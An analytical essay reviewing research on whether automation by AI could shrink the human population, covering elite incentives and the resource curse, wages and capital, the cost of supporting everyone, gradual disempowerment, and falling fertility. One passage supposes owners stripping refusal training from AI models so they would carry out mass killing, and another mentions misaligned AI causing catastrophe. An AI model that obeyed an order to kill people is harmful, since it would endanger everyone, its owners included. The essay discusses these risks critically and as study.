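Farmers also kept many animals they hardly used. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. A horse that can graze is cheap to keep, so its owner may not bother to get rid of it when it stops being useful.

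The comparison between horses and people is weakest on breeding, because farmers decided how many foals there would be, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, excerpted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee also point out that people, unlike horses, can own capital, so they can have an income even if nobody wants their labour, and that they can vote for policies that protect them.

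Neither advantage is secure. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that ownership is very uneven and becoming more so. Most American adults own some shares, often through a pension, but the richest tenth own most of the value. Votes protect people only while those in power respect the result. Carvalho cites research finding that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent strikes and riots. These would do much less damage to owners whose factories ran without workers. But democracy is more than a bargain over labour, since pensioners have a great deal of political power even though they no longer work.

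### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) give the most detailed account of these incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. A state funded by taxes gains from building schools, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. A company that needs scarce engineers has to pay them well. If machines did the work, spending on people would bring no such return.

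The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil needs productive taxpayers less. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentives even more, because oil eventually runs out and a state that exports it still needs some human workers, officials and soldiers.

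Countries that depend on oil revenue are therefore a good test of what happens when rulers can do without most people's work. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, and its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A public that controls its government before the new wealth arrives seems much more likely to get a share of it.

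Factors other than democracy have also made rulers generous. Autocrats ruled both Oman and Equatorial Guinea, and the two countries had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog (2023) set out to explain the difference in *From Rents to Welfare*.

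Oman's oil money did little for its people at first. In 1968, Sultan Said's budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schools would make rebellion more likely, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people there. A left-wing revolt that had begun in the south then threatened to spread across the country. In 1970 Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support and began building schools and clinics within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year.

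Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. In oil-rich states where an organised mass movement sought to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states without such a threat. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. Oil revenue let rulers pay for welfare, which they provided because they feared these movements.

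This is good evidence that rulers neglect people they neither need nor fear, but not that they kill them. The resource curse has left populations poor without shrinking them. Equatorial Guinea's government let many children die whom it had the money to save, yet the country's population has grown several times over since its president took power in 1979. Congo's population has about doubled since its wars ended in 2003.

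However, rulers of oil-rich states have always depended on ordinary people more than the owners of fully automated economies would. They still need human soldiers, and most also face possible intervention by stronger countries.

### Fear as a reason to kill or to give

Frase expects fear to lead eventually to killing, but in Oman it led mainly to schools and clinics, though the army also grew. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to survive once rulers create them, because taking benefits away gives opponents a cause to unite around. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away oil wealth can prevent conflict when the shares are large but can trigger it when they are small. Frase may therefore be right that grudging concessions would fail, but he seems too quick to assume that generous ones would fail too.

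Drago and Laine don't expect this protection to survive advanced AI. Surveillance could reveal nearly every serious plot, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising, so an autocrat would no longer have to buy anyone off. They add that a ruler who had been generous out of fear could go back to repression.

But the same machines would remove much of the reason for killing. If the poor could never threaten the rich, the rich would have no need to exterminate them in self-defence, though they might still stop providing for people they did not need.

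The danger that owners would kill people out of fear would therefore be greatest after machines had replaced most workers but before the owners felt safe. At that stage the owners would probably still depend on human soldiers, police and engineers, many of whom would have families among the intended victims and might refuse to take part. This reduces the danger somewhat, but a frightened government can do enormous harm even with forces it cannot rely on.

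Ideology could also provide a motive. Between 1939 and 1945, the German state killed more than 200,000 disabled people, whom its propaganda had described as a burden on taxpayers, so Kaczynski's phrase about a useless burden has a precedent. But an elite that killed most of its own population merely because they had no work would be unprecedented. The German victims were a small minority, and the killers' aims went far beyond saving money, because they also believed in a theory of racial health.

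Owners might also want other people around. Frase notes that hedge fund managers who earn a billion dollars in a year keep working to earn more, although nobody can spend that much on themselves. He thinks such people want status and power over others, and that the rich in an automated society might hire huge numbers of servants they didn't need. Owners who want that status would have a reason to keep other people alive, even if that would be an unpleasant way to live.

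### Land and energy

In Frase's account, the owners would kill people only if resources were too scarce for everyone to live as the rich do now. He hoped cheap energy might help avoid this, and wrote that solar power was on course to become cheaper than existing sources of electricity by 2020. In much of the world it did. Binder's estimates suggest that an automated economy could also produce far more than today's. Supporting people would then cost little relative to the owners' wealth.

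Some things can stay scarce even when goods are cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. This could happen without any owner wanting people dead, because people would lose their land and food to whoever could pay more. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries to support people "in high style".

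Waste heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth, whatever the technology. If the world kept the extra heat to 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, it could use about 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times as much as now. That would warm the planet by roughly 2 degrees Celsius once knock-on effects are included. Eight billion people living like average Americans, at close to 10 kilowatts each, would need 80 terawatts, or about 7 percent of the limit. An owner who killed everyone would commit an extraordinary crime to gain only that 7 percent. The owner could get most of the same energy by cutting each person's share to 1 kilowatt, which would leave people poor but alive.

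Land is harder to share because places differ, and two people can't both have the same empty coastline. An owner who wants the land could evict the people on it without killing them, though they might then have nowhere to grow food.

The history of colonialism is more worrying here than the history of horses. Carvalho calls it the closest precedent for what he fears, mainly because colonised societies lost their skills and ways of life. Settlers in North America and Australia also often wanted indigenous people's land more than their labour. Unlike horses, indigenous people could own property, organise and fight, yet their numbers still collapsed. Disease caused most of the deaths, but war, eviction and hunger added to them. The surviving populations have since grown, so even this precedent is one of terrible population loss, not extinction.

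Scarcity also depends on what owners want. Drago and Laine warn that neither human greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. A country racing to build more data centres and weapons than its rival might treat every farm as a site for solar panels, however rich it already was. Frase's table separates scarcity from abundance, but he accepts that there are many points in between. A society could have more food and medicine than it could use and still fight over land.

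### Automated force

An owner who did want most people dead would need a force that would carry out the order. Human soldiers have sometimes obeyed such orders and sometimes refused. Eibl and Hertog list defections by security forces among the main risks of repression for a ruler. Drago and Laine note that with an army of machines, fewer people would have to go along with a decision, and software could restrict who gives orders.

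They also describe how weapons have shifted power before. Bronze was scarce, so the small class of chariot-riding warriors who could use it dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. AI weapons could have either effect. If they depended on a few huge data centres, they would favour the owners of those centres. If anyone could build an effective drone cheaply, an unarmed public might soon arm itself.

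Surveillance is further along. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that unrest then declines. China also exports this technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. But watching a population is much easier than replacing the people who police it. Humanoid robots in 2026 are few, and most can do little useful work, so no ruler could yet govern a city with them. Millions of general-purpose robots would change this, because the software update that RAND worried about could also turn them into a police force.

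An owner would also need machines that would carry out the killing. AI companies train their models to refuse to help with mass killing, so an owner would have to remove that training or build models without it. Other owners would have good reason to object, because an AI that would kill billions of people on one person's order could kill them too.

### Rival owners, secrecy and resistance

The owners would be competing companies and hostile governments, although Kaczynski wrote about the elite as if it were one person. A government would see an attack on its people as an act of war. Owners might also disagree on moral grounds. If each of ten owners independently had an 80 percent chance of accepting a plan to reduce the population, the chance that all ten would accept it would be about 11 percent. A single owner who refused could shelter, warn or arm people.

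Rivalry protects people much less if each owner controls its own territory, because a government doesn't need foreign agreement to abandon or kill its own citizens. It would protect nobody if one owner defeated all the others. Drago and Laine expect AI to develop slowly enough to leave several centres of power, but they see a massive risk in power being concentrated in one actor, since nobody could correct that actor's mistakes or crimes.

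Competition could also make owners less generous. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to support the public could fall behind countries that didn't. Whether this matters depends on the size of the tax. Like Pueyo's firms, an owner who gave away 1 percent of earnings would fall behind rivals only slowly. Competition would have to be close to war to rule out such a small sacrifice.

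A plan to kill most of humanity would also have to stay secret until it was too late to stop. Suppose a thousand people know about it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year. The chance of keeping it secret for five years is less than 1 percent. If machines do the work and only ten people know, the chance rises to 95 percent. Automation may therefore reduce the risk of a leak even more than it reduces the need for soldiers. Rivals with good AI of their own might still notice the preparations, and the killing itself would be impossible to hide.

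Public resistance can have some effect even on a brutal government. In August 1941, after a Catholic bishop gave a sermon denouncing the killing of disabled people, Hitler ordered a halt to the main gassing programme. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly, through drugs and starvation, so the exposure forced the killers to change their methods but did not save most of the people still at risk.

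Resistance is likely to be most effective early, while owners still need people's cooperation. Workers can strike, voters can break up or tax the companies, and soldiers can refuse orders. Carvalho wants governments to act before a few firms become too powerful, by using competition policy and choosing some legislators at random from the population. He also wants more countries to develop their own AI. He worries that people will not use their power while they have it, because AI surveillance discourages protest and AI-generated entertainment distracts them. The distraction argument is more speculative, since people without work might also have more time for politics.

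The owners of the machines seem unlikely to create a small society without work by deliberately killing people, though they could commit massacres. They would need a reason to kill even when they were safe and had plenty, machines that obeyed them, and rivals who didn't interfere. A single dictator with overwhelming power could meet most of these conditions, and everyone else's survival would then depend on that person's character.

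### Pressure to have fewer children

An elite that wanted fewer people could instead try to lower the birth rate, which might meet less resistance because it wouldn't require killing anyone, but it would be very slow. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the last, and going from eight billion people to ten million would take nearly ten generations, or about 290 years. At one child for every two women, it would still take about 145 years. Few rulers have pursued any policy for that long, though an owner who expected AI to extend his own life might be more patient.

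China's government limited many couples to one child for about 35 years, sometimes through forced abortions and sterilisations. The population still grew until 2021, partly because so many people were young when the policy began. Even a state with great power over its citizens could not shrink its population quickly by limiting births.

A secret programme to reduce births would shrink the population quickly only if it made most people infertile, and it could not stay secret because hospitals would notice the missing births within about a year. Milder pressure, such as propaganda or a payment for staying childless, would be harder to distinguish from ordinary social change. The owners might not need such pressure, since birth rates have already fallen in most rich countries without any plan to shrink the population.

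### Neglect

Neglect is the most plausible way for indifferent owners to cause many deaths, because it needs no conspiracy, army or agreement among rivals. It is also the outcome that follows most directly from the intelligence curse.

But if the owners only withdrew from society, the rest of the economy could continue without them. The people outside would still want food, clothes and houses, and would still know how to make them. The world feeds eight billion people today without robots. If the owners left everyone else enough land, energy and machinery, there could be two economies side by side, one extremely rich and the other much like today's.

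People could lose this option in two ways. Owners might take the land and energy for themselves, which would bring back scarcity, or people might come to depend on machines so completely that they could no longer manage without them. Carvalho describes how this dependence could develop. A student who sees AI beat 85 percent of human programmers has less reason to learn programming, so the next group of programmers is weaker and the case for using AI becomes stronger. Fewer skilled people also means fewer teachers and role models. He compares this to Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire, when literacy declined sharply.

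After a few generations of this, an owner could cause a famine without using weapons, by turning off the machines. The number of deaths would depend on how suddenly the support ended and how much people could relearn in time. If the owner withdrew support over decades, people would have a chance to return to farming, but a sudden end could kill billions, because cities store little food and depend on deliveries. Communities that had kept their own farms, seeds and tools would be the most likely to survive, so the result might be a smaller, poorer population living by its own work alongside owners supported by their machines.

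The people most exposed to neglect may be foreigners. The economist Patrick Francois expects successful societies to be those where the owners of machines share their income with people who have only their labour to sell. But countries rarely share on that scale with people outside their borders, and Drago and Laine doubt that states would extend a basic income to non-citizens. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Nearly four in five people live elsewhere, and hardly any of them have a say in how either country is run.

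## How people would live without wages

Most people live on wages, their own or a relative's, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing wages. If machines did every job, many people could lose the means to buy food, even if the machines' owners never decided to abandon them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which businesses adopt AI widely, people lose their jobs, and some can no longer afford what they need to survive.

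Whether the population would fall depends on how low wages went, what other income people had, and what they had to pay for food, land and energy.

### Wages when machines can do every task

When a machine can do someone's job, an employer will still hire the person if they cost less than the machine. The cost of the machine therefore sets a ceiling on the person's wage but doesn't cut it to zero. Economists disagree about how far that ceiling would fall.

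In the economist Robin Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers are expensive at first and do only a few jobs. They make people in the other jobs more productive, so wages rise. Once a computer can replace a worker at the going wage, investors keep buying computers until human work is worth no more than the computers that could replace it. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years. At that rate, someone who earned $240 a day when computers first matched them would earn less than $3 a day 13 years later. Hanson accepts that wages might fall below what a person needs to live.

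In the same model, the economy grows by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. People who kept a constant share of the world's capital would therefore get rapidly richer while their wages collapsed.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which need not. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people. Workers earn at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing a nurse would tie up chips that could produce $100 a day elsewhere, the nurse can earn up to $100 a day.

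That ceiling stays fixed while the supply of computing power grows, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would together perform only about 10^28.

Workers' pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls, because total income may grow faster than the share shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level at which wages would be highest in all twelve industrialised economies it covers.

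Restrepo goes further and proves that, in his model, total wages can't fall below their level before AI arrived. Suppose a small, typical group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked there as they used to. They would produce as much as they did before AI. In an efficient economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already be contributing, and earning, at least that much.

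The proof covers workers as a group, so some could lose nearly everything while others gained. It also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would have to compete with the machines for land and energy.

The two models disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about the returns to computing power. Restrepo assumes that each extra unit adds as much output as the last, so computing power keeps its value and wages don't fall. Hanson assumes that each extra unit adds less, as it would if something like land were in fixed supply, so computing power keeps losing value and the wages tied to it keep falling. Restrepo's assumption seems more realistic until machines begin to run short of land and energy, and Hanson's after that.

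Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. In one version of Hanson's model, people still produce 5 percent of output through such work, and wages then rise with the economy. Five percent of an economy ten times the present size would be half of everything the world produces today, not far below what all workers earn now. However, the money would go to whoever customers wanted to hire, and a lorry driver who had lost their job may not have the skills for such work.

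### Living on capital

If wages did collapse, people who owned part of the machine economy could live on the returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect this ownership to become extremely unequal. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless something interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn better returns than everyone else. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it, so accumulating more of it lowered its returns and raised wages. Robots that need no operators would remove this limit on inequality.

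Many people would start with nothing, since about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A house would still provide shelter, but an ordinary one in Kansas City would be of little use to an automated economy.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. American incomes have a coefficient of 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could bring the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns.

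Even with such extraordinary inequality, whether people survive depends on how much the poorest have. At a return of 5 percent a year, about $22,000 of capital produces $3 a day. If a fast-growing automated economy paid 50 percent, $2,200 would be enough. A modest stake could therefore keep someone alive indefinitely, but a person who spent it or lost it to fraud would have no wages to rebuild it. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how quickly people can spend their capital.

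Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people, or that capital keep accumulating forever without its returns falling too low to attract savers. A shortage of land would lower returns, and rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that graphics chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year, so an owner would need to earn about a third of the purchase price annually to justify buying them.

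If accumulation stopped early, capital might take 70 percent of income and leave workers 30 percent. In an economy ten times as large, that 30 percent would be three times today's entire output, so workers in Albrecht's scenario would be comfortable on average. His objection is strong while people still do some jobs better than machines, but weaker under full automation, when machines are by definition close to perfect substitutes for people. An automated economy that doubled every 15 months, as Binder calculates, would also earn enough to replace its chips, at least until it ran short of land or energy.

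The disagreement matters for taxes. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital worldwide. Albrecht replies that while people still earn wages, such a tax would discourage investment and so lower their pay. But *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they depend on it for revenue, because afterwards they would have less reason to care what citizens need. A tax that began low and rose automatically as labour's share of income fell might meet both concerns.

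### The cost of supporting everyone

People with neither wages nor capital would depend on public payments or charity. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, a reasonable figure for bare survival. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, compared with world output of roughly $200 trillion at purchasing-power prices, which adjust for what money buys in each country.

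| Daily income per person | Yearly cost for 8.2 billion people | Share of current world output | Share of output ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $9 trillion | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| $10 | $30 trillion | 15% | 1.5% |
| $30 | $90 trillion | 45% | 4.5% |

Thirty dollars a day is close to the poverty line in many rich countries. Governments could hardly collect 45 percent of today's output for this purpose, because much of it depends on people who work for their pay. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should be easier in this respect in an automated economy, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as a reward for hard work.

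Income from land, oil and other natural resources could pay for survival by itself. Trammell and Patel put it at about 5 percent of world income. That is $10 trillion today, slightly more than the cost of giving everyone $3 a day. If the share stayed at 5 percent in an economy ten times larger, it would provide $33 a day per person. They reject a resource tax as a way to limit inequality because it would leave most capital untouched, but keeping people alive is a much easier goal. Landowners also couldn't avoid the tax by moving their land abroad. But governments would have to take nearly all of this income and share it across borders, and none has ever agreed to anything like that.

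Public ownership could also provide income. Withdrawing 3 percent a year from Norway's oil fund would pay each Norwegian about $25 a day. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone.

Any such scheme would need rules about who qualifies. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his warning about giving every new person or digital mind a share of a common pool. Programs can copy themselves far faster than people can have children. If there were ten digital minds for every human, and all of them claimed equal shares, each share would fall to one-eleventh of its original size.

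### If land and energy become expensive

These costs assume present prices. If food accounts for $2 of the $3 a day, and its price rises tenfold because machines compete for farmland, the same goods would cost $21 a day, or $63 trillion a year for everyone. That is 31 percent of today's output but only 3 percent if output also grew tenfold, so the world could still afford it. But a person who received a fixed $3 a day could buy only a seventh of what they needed. Payments would have to rise with food and energy prices, or governments would have to supply food directly or reserve land for growing it.

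*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines as two populations that share a fixed supply of land and energy. Each population grows or shrinks according to how much its members consume. The human population would shrink if machines could keep multiplying at prices too high for people to feed themselves, as in Moravec's account of robot industries outbidding people. Korinek and Stiglitz warn of a "Malthusian destiny", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until food runs short.

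Higher land prices could make food unaffordable, which is the clearest way for the human population to shrink by accident. But they also make landowners richer. Restrepo points out that income from wages and land together would still rise, even if wages alone fell. A farmer who owned enough land could still eat what it produced, while a tenant farmer might be outbid for the land by a solar company. If the public owned the land, or the government taxed its rent heavily, higher land prices would also raise the money to pay for people's food.

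### Gradual disempowerment

All this support would last only as long as governments were willing to provide it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Those systems have served people reasonably well because they depended on people to run them, and that dependence disappears as AI replaces human work and judgement.

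People would lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. AI would produce more and more of what they read and watch, and would even provide companionship. The state would need its citizens less, as in Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, and AI would do the work of its officials. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. People without money have trouble influencing politics, for example, and a culture that favours handing decisions to AI gives them less reason to try. The intelligence curse is mostly about the incentives of powerful people, but in this account even the powerful could lose control.

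The claim about culture may be the most original part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that past societies had to keep people alive and productive, because those whose customs ruined their workers fell behind. In an automated economy, a country could adopt an ideology that favoured human extinction without becoming poorer. Davidson still expects such ideas to lose, because people have a strong instinct to stay alive and would have the money to decide which ideas spread.

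He rejects the larger conclusion unless the AI is misaligned. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own them, and if they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent. The few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He thinks everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people ending up with nearly all of it, or than misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

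This is a good argument that somebody would stay in charge, but it offers little comfort to people without capital.

Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that control can become a formality. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. The example is weaker than it looks, because British kings noticed they were losing their powers and fought to keep them, giving them up only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

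Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises the whole scenario for assuming that every reaction makes matters worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of losing their livelihoods could lead people to organise against AI before it had replaced them. An unopposed slide into poverty is therefore unlikely. Opposition might win people lasting rights to a share of the machines' output, but it might also start conflicts that kill people.

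Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production might have another source of influence, the ability to cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. They add that a society might find a safer way to give everyone some power of this kind. In a comment on their essay, a contributor to the work on gradual disempowerment objects that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, governments would see a large, free population as a danger and have a reason to want a smaller one. This last objection seems decisive, because a permanent threat of mass violence would sustain fear, which is one of the few motives for killing people.

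### Countries with and without AI companies

A country without AI companies might have nothing to tax. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machinery and employ underused workers to run it. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once factories need no workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

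Natural resources would help people in some countries. Gulf states already use their oil to attract American data centres. But natural resources generate only about 5 percent of world income today, so the world's poorest countries would receive only that share even if they owned every natural resource on Earth. In practice, foreigners own a large share of the resources in their territory. In South Africa the foreign share is about half.

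Countries that now sell mainly labour would be worst off. Bangladesh earns most of its export income from clothing, which robots could sew anywhere. Its people could keep farming and trading with each other, much like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AI, so their incomes wouldn't have to fall to zero. But they would struggle to pay for imported fuel, fertiliser and medicine. Unintended famine would be most likely in places that import much of their food and have nothing to sell except labour.

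Even countries with plenty of capital could find that capital hard to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new earnings into the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 100 percent, this would take about seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need international agreement. They also fear that a country outside the agreement could attract enough investment to outgrow all the others, which could then no longer force it to join.

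The remaining possibility is aid. Paying $3 a day to everyone outside the United States and China would cost about $7 trillion a year, roughly 10 percent of the two countries' combined output at purchasing-power prices, or 1 percent if their output grew tenfold. The need would be smaller, because many of those people live in rich countries with capital of their own. But rich countries now give only about 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid. At that rate, the United States and China would have to grow their output more than thirtyfold to cover the full $7 trillion.

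## Whether people would have fewer children

Even if everyone had enough to live on, the population could shrink because people had too few children to replace themselves. Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, has predicted that AI will have this effect, and his prediction was widely reported. According to NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025), he expects machines to take over most of what people do, and thinks people will be reluctant to have children who are destined for unemployment. The world's population could then fall to 100 million, about the current population of Vietnam, by "2300 or 2380". Yardbarker's *Tech Professor Issues Stark Warning* reports that he also expects AI to replace relationships.

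Kak attributes the figure to demographers, but neither report names one or describes a model. His evidence is the recent population decline in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. He says he isn't claiming that these trends will continue, only that they are very hard to reverse. Birth rates in those places fell below replacement long before AI could do anyone's job, so these trends show that birth rates can stay low for decades but don't show that AI lowers them.

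### The arithmetic behind 100 million

For the population to fall from 8.2 billion in 2025 to 100 million in 2300, as Kak predicts, women worldwide would have to average about 1.3 births. That is an 82-fold fall over about 9.2 generations of 30 years, so each generation would have to be 0.62 times the size of the last. Where few children die, a population replaces itself if women average about 2.1 children, and 0.62 times 2.1 is about 1.3. If the date is 2380, an average of about 1.45 would be low enough.

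The table applies the same sum to other birth rates, assuming that the whole world moved to each rate at once and stayed there.

| Births per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Population in 2300 | When it reaches 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 2 billion | About 2880 |
| 1.6 | 0.76 | 680 million | About 2510 |
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 100 million | About 2300 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 9 million | About 2200 |

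Some countries already have fertility rates near or below 1.3 births per woman. In 2025 the rate was 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. It would be far more unusual for the whole world to stay at 1.3 for almost three centuries.

The sum also leaves out people's ages. Large generations born several decades ago are still having children, and older people are living longer, so a population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls below replacement. If the world's population peaked at nine billion in 2056, women would then have to average about 1.2 births each for it to fall to 100 million by 2300. The population would also fall more slowly if people had children later, because there would be fewer generations in the same period.

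If people lived longer, more of them would be alive at once for the same number of births. If lifespans doubled, the population would eventually be twice as large as in the table. At 1.3 births per woman, that would delay the fall by about 43 years. If medicine ended ageing, the population could grow even with one child per woman, which would be closer to the overpopulation Good expected than to Kak's prediction.

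Perhaps the most serious omission is the difference between groups, which a worldwide average hides. Suppose 1 percent of today's population, or 82 million people, and all their descendants had 2.5 children per woman. That group would number about 400 million by 2300, four times Kak's total for the whole world, whatever everyone else did. But if a fifth of each generation left and adopted the majority's habits, the group would shrink to about 50 million. A long decline therefore requires small families to spread to nearly every group, or enough children from groups with large families to keep joining the majority.

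### Where births are heading without AI

World fertility has already fallen from 4.9 births per woman in the 1950s to about 2.3 in 2023. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) reports that 136 countries and territories are now below 2.1, compared with four in 1950. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which has the newest official projections, gives an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak this century. In its central projection, the population reaches 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

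Two economists, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), expect the population to peak much sooner, at around nine billion in about 2056 if current trends continue. In *Terra Incognita*, they argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20 births per woman, because more children die young in poor countries. The UN estimates fertility at 2.23 for 2026, but they get 2.19 at most after adjusting for recent birth registrations. They accept that a gap this small could be measurement error.

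Recent birth data support them. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Since 2015, the UN has lowered its population projection for 2100 by about a billion people. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found downward trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and none of those trends is levelling off.

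The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, projects world fertility of 1.8 children per woman in 2050 and 1.6 in 2100. If the rate then stayed at 1.6, the population would eventually fall to a small fraction of its present size even without AI. AI would have to lead three women in ten to have one child fewer to lower the rate from 1.6 to Kak's 1.3. That change is much less dramatic than his prediction sounds, and it would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes of falling births.

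Demographers disagree about those causes. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the usual explanations, such as housing costs or women's education, can explain the whole pattern. They conjecture instead that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They expect East Asia to stay near 1 birth per woman, Latin America around 1.2 and northern Europe perhaps near 1.5, though they say AI could change all of this.

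### Births where robots replaced workers

Industrial robots have been replacing some workers for decades, so researchers can check whether births fell where robots arrived. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) compared 741 American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) between 2005 and 2016. Nobody records where each robot is, so the study estimated each zone's exposure from national robot numbers and the local mix of industries in 1990. Local booms and slumps might affect both robots and births, so it used only the part of the change in exposure predicted by robot adoption in Europe.

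An extra 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers had no detectable effect on overall fertility. Births to married women fell by 12 percent, but births to unmarried women rose by 15 percent. Married women had more of the births, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Men's incomes fell by 5.8 percent, while women's hardly changed. Anelli and colleagues suggest that men became less attractive as husbands. They also found more divorce and more unmarried couples living together.

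Kak's argument depends on people losing their jobs, but in this study total employment rose in the areas with more robots. Workers mostly moved from well-paid factory jobs to lower-paid service jobs. The proposed mechanism also depends on men's wages falling relative to women's. If machines took everyone's job, both sexes would lose their wages, and the effect on marriage is unclear.

In Europe, the effects of robots on fertility are small and inconsistent. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, analysed regions of Germany, France, Italy, the UK, and Czechia and Poland combined. Total fertility fell significantly only in Italy, by 0.00118 births per woman for each extra robot per 10,000 workers. If the effect stayed proportional, a hundred extra robots per 10,000 workers would lower it by about 0.12. The Italian result was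 significant only at the 10 percent level, which means that if robots had no effect, chance would produce such a result one time in ten. Across five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result would be 41 percent.

There is better evidence that robots reduce births among the people most likely to lose out from them. In German regions with less-educated populations, total fertility fell by 0.0016 for each extra robot per 10,000 workers, and the effect weakened as education rose. The effect on fertility also tended to be more negative in heavily industrial regions, though not in Czechia and Poland, where labour is cheaper and robots are less likely to replace workers.

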